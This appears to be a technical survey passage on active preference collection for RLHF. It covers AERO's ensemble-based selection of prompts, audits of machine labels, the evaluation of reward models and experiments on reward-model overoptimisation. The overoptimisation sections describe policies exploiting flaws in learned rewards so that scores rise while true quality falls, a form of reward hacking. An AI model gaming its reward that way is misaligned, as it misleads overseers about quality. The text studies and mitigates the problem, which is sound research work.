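The threshold is relative, so some prompts would still go to the rater even if the heads agreed on nearly every prompt in a batch. In the experiments, the rater received 19% to 66% of the prompts in a batch.

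AERO's votes reflect disagreement about the reward, whereas Oh and colleagues picked prompts by how unpredictable the policy's own responses were.

### Why machine labels don't train the reward model

Suppose the heads all predict that one response will win 80% of the time. If raters labelled many such pairs, about a fifth of the labels would favour the other response, which would keep the prediction near 80%. The ensemble's own label always favours the predicted winner, so training on it would push the prediction towards 100% without any new evidence. The heads would also agree more, so similar prompts would be less likely to reach a rater.

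In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) observed a loop of this kind in language models trained on mathematics problems. The training treated a model's most common answer to each problem as correct. Performance improved at first and then collapsed, while the share of correct labels kept falling. Ignoring the wrong labels prevented the collapse. AERO breaks the loop at the reward model, but its policy still learns from any wrong machine labels.

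### Leaving out near-even pairs

Heads can also split their votes between two almost identical answers, and a rater's choice between them would reveal little. AERO therefore computes the entropy of each head's predicted preference for a pair, averages it over the heads, and excludes the pair if the average is above 0.6. For a single head, entropy above 0.6 means a prediction between 29% and 71%. AERO excludes a pair if every head predicts 50%, which gives an average of 0.69, but keeps it if half the heads predict 95% and half predict 5%, which gives 0.20. It skips a prompt that has no suitable pair left.

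The filter removed about 5.5% of the training pairs and helped slightly. It avoids the near-ties on which Zhao and Jun's rule can use many labels, but it can also discard pairs that the heads haven't yet learned to predict, since undertrained heads tend to give probabilities near 50% too. That risk is one reason for the eight initial batches. The experiments can't show how well the filter handles disagreement among people, because the simulated rater was a reward model that always gave the same answer to the same pair.

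### What AERO saved

The table gives final length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, with the number of queries to the rater in brackets.

| Starting model | Online DPO | SEA | AERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 40.47% (38,400) | 44.36% (27,300) | 44.39% (18,300) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 12.85% (64,000) | 14.23% (45,300) | 15.32% (31,500) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8.81% (64,000) | 11.54% (45,300) | 11.71% (27,300) |

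On Llama-3-8B, AERO matched SEA with a third fewer queries, but each method had only one run. On Arena-Hard, a harder benchmark, the same models scored about the same as each other and as the untrained starting point. The gain on Qwen is clearer, where AERO led SEA by about 1.1 points over three runs, with standard errors of 0.4 and 0.2. On the one-billion-parameter Llama model, the two methods scored nearly the same, but AERO used 40% fewer queries.

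To test whether the choice of prompts mattered, Singhal and colleagues also sent the rater the same share of prompts chosen at random. AERO had a higher average win rate at every number of queries they compared and did better overall in each of the three runs.

The adaptive threshold matters much less, since always sending the most contested 46% of prompts worked nearly as well. In a single run, sending only the most contested 15% gave a final win rate of 66.2% against the starting model with 10,400 queries, while AERO reached about 64% with roughly 27,000. Otsu's method splits the scores at a natural division regardless of what a label costs, and here it seems to have requested far more labels than necessary. These win rates come from the same reward model that supplied the labels, so an independent judge might rank the shares differently.

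AERO needs fewer labels than online DPO but more computing. On the smallest model, three AERO runs took about 160 GPU-hours and 82,000 queries, compared with 67 GPU-hours and 192,000 queries for online DPO. The 110,000 labels saved would have cost about $143,000 at the $1.30 per human-labelled example that Banerjee and colleagues estimated. If a cheap machine rater supplied the labels instead, the extra computing might not be worthwhile.

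### When the heads agree and are wrong

The main risk is that no human checks a prompt on which every head makes the same mistake. In a separate run, Singhal and colleagues asked the simulated rater about all 6,381 pairs that the ensemble had labelled. The ensemble's labels matched the rater's on 76.4% of them, so nearly one in four was wrong, even though these were the ensemble's most confident pairs on the prompts where its heads disagreed least.

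Das and colleagues' example shows how the heads can agree and still be wrong. Suppose training on ordinary prompts gives every head a weight of about 5 on the first feature, while the weights on the second, which the labels don't cover, still vary randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 1. On the rare prompt, the heads then predict a difference of about −2.5, with a standard deviation of 0.9. About 96% of the time, all 20 would choose the wrong response, and in that case AERO would leave the prompt to the reward model. APO would send it to a rater because no earlier comparison covers the second feature. A project could combine the two rules and ask a rater whenever the heads disagree or the prompt is unlike those already labelled.

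A random audit would catch some of the remaining errors. In each run on the smallest model, AERO left about 34,000 prompts to the ensemble. Sending a random 5% of these to raters would add 1,700 labels, about 6% more than AERO already used, which is enough to estimate the ensemble's error rate to within about two percentage points. The audit has to be random because selecting only doubtful cases would miss the errors on which the ensemble's heads agree. The raters' labels can also train the reward model.

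An audit may not be enough to keep training from collapsing. When Wang and colleagues corrected wrong labels at random, or selected them based on the distribution of the model's answers, training still collapsed. It did much better when they corrected the labels that would change the training signal most. Their practical method predicts which labels those are, obtains correct answers to 20% of the problems, and discards other problems whose labels look unreliable. AERO could similarly exclude whole categories of prompt that fail the audit until raters have labelled enough of them.

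A project also learns little about rare prompts from a 5% audit. If a kind of prompt makes up 0.1% of the 34,000, the audit would include only one or two examples. If the project can identify such prompts in advance, as it often can with medical or legal questions, it should audit a much larger share of them.

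## Checking whether exploration improved the reward model and the policy

Testing whether exploration produced more useful labels than passive sampling requires a control run that trains a second reward model and policy on passively sampled comparisons, with the same prompts, number of labels and training settings. Results also vary by chance between training runs, so each version should run several times if the budget allows.

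### Keeping test pairs away from the selection rule

The usual test of a reward model is its accuracy, the share of raters' choices that it predicts correctly. Accuracy on the newest labels is misleading, because a rule that picks uncertain pairs picks hard ones. Suppose a reward model predicts 80% of choices on random pairs but only 55% on the pairs it finds most uncertain. After each update the rule picks new hard pairs, so accuracy on selected pairs could stay at 55% while accuracy on random pairs climbed to 90%. Rules designed to select pairs with a large gap in quality, such as DeltaUCB, favor easier pairs, so accuracy on their newest labels makes the reward model look better than it is.

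A project should therefore set aside random test prompts before exploration begins and never train on them. It can then collect three sets of labels:

1. **Old data.** The starting model writes two responses to each test prompt, and raters compare them once.
2. **Fresh pairs.** After each round, the current policy writes two new responses to each test prompt for raters to compare.
3. **Top-scored responses.** The current policy writes 16 responses, and raters compare the one with the highest learned score with another chosen at random.

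Accuracy on old data shows whether the reward model still ranks the policy's early responses correctly, while fresh pairs test it on what the policy writes now. For top-scored responses, it is useful to compare the predicted and actual win rates. If the reward model predicts that these responses will win 90% of the time and raters choose them 65% of the time, it is overrating them.

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) checked fresh responses against an answer key, covering all 25,600 that the policy wrote in each training run. The average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy, and the gap between the two stayed flat. Without an answer key, people can't label every response, but labeling a few hundred random ones per round would reveal a gap that was growing quickly.

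Disagreement among raters limits how often any reward model can match their labels. If two raters agree on 62.5% of pairs, each picks the more popular response about 75% of the time, assuming all the pairs are equally hard. Even a perfect reward model would then match only 75% of single labels. Collecting a second label on part of each test set shows whether a drop in accuracy came from a worse reward model or harder pairs.

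### How many pairs an audit needs

With $n$ random pairs and accuracy $p$, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For 400 pairs at 70%, that is 2.3 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 65.5% to 74.5%. This is enough to notice a collapse but not to confirm a modest improvement. To tell accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ apart on separate sets of pairs, each set needs about

$$n \approx (1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

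The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Distinguishing 70% from 75% requires about 1,250 pairs per group.

Testing both reward models on the same pairs takes fewer pairs than testing them on separate sets, because only pairs that one model gets right and the other gets wrong help show which is more accurate. If only the better model is right on 10% of pairs and only the worse one is right on 5%, fewer than 500 pairs are enough to detect the difference.

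Adding more raters doesn't make up for having too few pairs. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), 100 people each judged the same 400 pairs of an AI answer and a real answer from an online platform. The researchers randomised which answer appeared on the left and hid vote counts and authors' names, which are good precautions for any audit. The resulting 40,000 preference judgements showed in detail how much people disagree. But the 400 pairs were split across three comparisons, so each win rate was based on about 134 majority votes. For a win rate of 50%, the 95% interval is still about 42% to 58%.

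Raters should also compare the two final policies directly. It takes about 780 comparisons to tell a 55% win rate from an even split. Banerjee and colleagues estimated that each human-labelled example costs $1.30, so these comparisons would cost about $1,000.

### Why higher accuracy may not give a better policy

Suppose 1% of a policy's responses are worthless, but the reward model scores them above all the others, which it ranks perfectly. Only about 2% of random pairs contain exactly one worthless response, so the reward model's accuracy is about 98%. But when it picks the best of 100 responses, it picks a worthless one 63% of the time. Another reward model that made mistakes only between nearly equal responses could be less accurate but much more useful. In line with this example, *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) cites a finding that a reward model's worst results predict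 the trained policy's performance better than its average does.

A reward model can also rank responses correctly but give them nearly equal scores. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of responses that score above the policy's average, so the policy has little to learn from when its usual responses all score about the same. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as one over the cube root of the reward's variance. With a thousandth of the variance, this lower limit on training time is ten times as high.

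The experiment used a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, and a large reward model simulated the human raters. Some of the reward models being tested learned from pairs of responses written by the policy, others from responses in the UltraFeedback dataset, and others from a mixture. The experiment also compressed the simulated rater's scores into a narrower range without changing their order.

| Source of the reward model's training pairs | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses | Reward variance |
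|---|---|---|---|
| The policy only | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.63 |
| Half and half | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.56 |
| UltraFeedback only | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.31 |
| None (true scores squeezed together) | 100% | 100% | 0.11 |

The policy improved much more slowly with the squeezed scores than with less accurate reward models. After one pass through the prompts, the true improvement correlated at 0.83 with variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses, and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. The correlations with accuracy are negative largely because of the artificial model in the last row, and the calculation used only a handful of reward models. Accuracy still mattered in longer training, where the policies trained on imperfect reward models stopped improving sooner and sometimes got worse.

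The first and third rows of the table show why an audit should separate old and fresh data. A team that checked only UltraFeedback responses would choose the reward model that predicts worst on responses from the team's own policy.

A public benchmark has the same limitation. *RewardBench 2* (2025) measures how often a reward model picks the one correct response out of four in most of its categories. Across 113 reward models, the score correlated at 0.87 with how well each model picked the best of 16 responses. But in reinforcement learning with 17 reward models, policies ended up about equally good for any score from 49.8 to 68.5, and did much worse when the reward model came from a different base model than the policy or had learned from different prompts. The benchmark can help a project reject a bad reward model, but it can't show whether exploration improved a decent one.

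### When the learned score rises and quality falls

Overoptimisation occurs when a policy trains for too long on an imperfect reward model, so that its score from that model keeps rising while the true quality of its responses levels off and then falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) produced the standard measurements of it at OpenAI, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the true, or gold, reward. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then trained policies on the smaller models' scores.

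Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. The gold reward followed

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d) \qquad\text{and}\qquad R_{\text{best of }n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where the constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and the method, and this $\beta$ is not the weight of the KL penalty. With invented values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.3$, the gold reward under reinforcement learning is 2.6 at a divergence of 25, 3.1 at 100, 2.0 at 400 and below zero at 900.

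Gao and colleagues distinguish two main ways in which the reward model misleads the policy. First, choosing responses with high scores favors those that the reward model happened to overrate. If true rewards and errors vary equally and both follow a bell curve, only half of any predicted gain is real. This slows improvement but can't reverse it. Second, the reward model can misjudge responses unlike those in the comparisons, which causes most of the decline in true reward. For example, if longer answers were always better in the data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping. New comparisons from the current policy should correct this second kind of error.

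More labels raised the gold reward in these experiments, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were little better than chance. Training on the same labels four times instead of once made no difference, while collecting four times as many labels helped substantially. Methods without a separate reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods like DPO, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality.

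Gao and colleagues also used their formula to predict the benefit of collecting new labels. If $k$ rounds each cover an equal part of the distance $d$, the final gold reward would rise by $\beta d\log k$. In the example, four rounds would raise it from 2.0 to 10.3 at a divergence of 400. The calculation assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and that distances add up. They expected it to fail when rounds became too short.

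### Whether fresh comparisons reduce overoptimisation

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this over four rounds. In each round, a seven-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled responses to 1,000 prompts. The policy had 410 million parameters, the learned reward models had 70 or 160 million, and the KL penalty was very weak, which made overoptimisation easy to see. After one round, the gold reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. After four rounds, it stayed positive at high divergences. But the gains were small by the third round and some overoptimisation remained, so the benefit did not keep growing as the formula predicts.

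Training the reward model on all the labels collected so far worked best. This gave it four times as many labels by the last round, so the improvement wasn't due only to the labels being fresh. Training on only the latest round's labels is a better test of whether fresh labels help, because the number of labels stayed constant, and this too prevented the collapse. Wolf and colleagues also found that a policy damaged in one round rarely recovered if training continued from it, even with a better reward model. Restarting from the original model each round was most reliable.

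Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tried to get the same benefit without new labels. They retrained the reward model on the old comparisons, giving more weight to those whose responses the current policy would be more likely to produce. On Reddit summaries, three stages of this raised a small model's win rate from 62.9% to 73.6%, averaged over three runs.

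The reweighting probably accounts for little of that gain. Raw probability ratios vary too much to use as weights, so the researchers raised them to the power of 0.001, which turns a ratio of a million into a weight of 1.014. They also measured the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one. In a single-run ablation, this second change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, compared with 68.6% for the two-stage method and 71.7% for the three-stage method. Reweighting also can't add information about kinds of responses that raters never compared.

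How much more could passive collection achieve just by growing? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that with $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards among responses and $p$ is the share of all responses that could answer a given prompt. Their model treats the rewards of different responses as independent. The best achievable gain grows at this rate too, so going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises it by only about 40%, ignoring $p$ and other constants. Experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons fitted this slow growth closely, although for the smallest reward model, growth with $\log M$ itself fitted about as well.

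The proof assumes that whoever chooses the pairs knows nothing about the rewards, so it doesn't cover active exploration. Its result is a baseline that methods that learn from earlier answers would have to beat. Aouad and colleagues leave those methods for future work.

These experiments support collecting fresh comparisons, but none of them tests whether an exploration bonus or a selection rule reduces overoptimisation further. A project could test this by plotting true quality against KL divergence for an exploring run and its control. If exploration helped, quality should peak higher, preferably at a greater divergence. A higher score from the learned reward model would not show that exploration helped, because that score also rises during overoptimisation.

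### Symptoms, causes and remedies

A project can often find the cause of a failure with a few hundred extra labels or with samples it already has.

| Symptom | Likely causes | Check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy's responses to a prompt become alike | Low sampling temperature; a reward model that overrates one kind of response; too much training between rounds | Count distinct answers among 16 samples from the current policy and from the starting model, at the same temperature | Restart from the starting model; bring responses from earlier policies into the pairs; label the overrated kind against others |
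| Ensemble members agree on nearly every pair | Members that started too much alike; training on the ensemble's own labels; a task the members have really learned | Measure accuracy on random pairs where they agree, and joint log loss | Give each member a different fixed random function or hold it near its own starting weights; send some random pairs to raters |
| Raters agree with each other little more than by chance on selected pairs | Near-ties; differences in taste; unclear instructions; careless work | Have several people judge the selected pairs, mixed with random pairs and a few with obvious answers | Filter out near-ties; clarify the instructions; get several labels on pairs that matter |
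| The learned score rises while the win rate falls | Overoptimisation; a judge whose preferences differ from the raters' | Have people compare the current policy's top-scored responses with an earlier policy's | Go back to the earlier policy, label fresh responses and retrain the reward model on all the labels |

Members of an ensemble should agree more as labels accumulate, but their agreement is a problem if raters keep contradicting the shared predictions. When raters contradict the reward model on selected pairs, the selection rule may be working as intended. If the raters agree with each other, those pairs have exposed an error in the reward model, but if they disagree, extra labels will mostly measure how divided people are.

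### When the simulated rater is also the judge

Most studies of exploration in language models use a reward model or another language model as the rater. Many use the same model to judge the result, as Asghari, Wolf, Ackermann and their colleagues did. Singhal and colleagues also did this in one test, but added AlpacaEval as an outside check.

Using the same model to label the training data and judge the policies is particularly risky in a study of exploration. Suppose the model rates bullet points too highly. A method that explores well will pick up this bias sooner than a passive one, so its policy will write more bullet points and the same model will judge it the winner more often. The experiment would correctly show that the method learned the simulated rater's preferences from fewer labels, but not that people would prefer the result. Ackermann and colleagues repeated their test with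 GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, and found a similar gain, from 57.0% to 70.4%. This makes it less likely that the gain depends on one reward model's quirks, but GPT-4.1 nano also did both the labeling and the judging.

Simulated raters also make the labels unusually easy to learn from. Asghari and colleagues drew each label from a Bradley-Terry model, the same model their learner assumed. Gao, Wolf and their colleagues, in their main experiments, always labeled the response with the higher gold reward as the preferred one.

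Random label noise alone may not be a serious problem. When Aouad and colleagues drew labels at random from a Bradley-Terry model, 33.6% of them differed from the noiseless labels, but the slow growth with $M$ remained. People's mistakes and differences are more systematic than that. One rater may always prefer the longer answer and another the shorter one, and many may miss the same false claim. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments leave out the gap between the labels people give and what they want.

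### What real raters make of selected pairs

Ziegler, Bai and their colleagues ran tests with paid raters that support collecting comparisons from more recent policies. There is much less evidence from human raters on whether it helps to choose which pairs they compare.

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compares active and random selection in simulated control, mostly using a program that always prefers the trajectory with the higher reward. When crowdworkers labelled the comparisons instead, none of the methods did better with active selection than with random. None of them predicted the labels very well either, so the result is better evidence about learning from a mixed crowd than about any one selection rule. The paper's method assumes a single rater, and the researchers leave groups of raters for future work.

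Selection can make disagreement more common by steering raters towards contested subjects. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of active learning for detecting hate speech on TikTok, reports that pairs of German-speaking annotators agreed on 56% to 69% of the items in contested topics and on over 90% in clear-cut ones. Classifying comments is a different task from comparing responses, but the same calculation applies to both. If people judge independently, at 62.5% agreement, the midpoint of the contested range, it takes about nine of them for the majority to be as reliable as one person's answer at 90% agreement. A rule that concentrates on contested topics may therefore need several labels for each pair of responses.

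Selected pairs may also take longer to judge. Asghari and colleagues give the example of a prompt asking why the US government issued a 1933 order on gold. Before any training on labels, their rule rated a pair of answers that differed by only a few words as least informative. In the pair it rated most informative, both answers gave the same main reason, but one added an explanation of the gold standard and the other added quotations from the source article. A careful rater has to check these additions against the article to choose between the answers.

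A rule that halves the number of labels saves no rater time if the selected pairs take twice as long to judge. Projects should therefore mix selected and random pairs without telling raters which are which, and record both agreement and time per pair. This is worth doing in the first weeks, when label quality is usually lowest. According to Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, teams can expect to throw out a larger share of the early batches than of later ones. Under active selection, discarding bad labels doesn't undo all their effects, because they have already influenced which pairs raters saw next.

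Outsiders can do little to fill these gaps by studying commercial data. Lambert reports that, as of 2026, no open model has come with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it.
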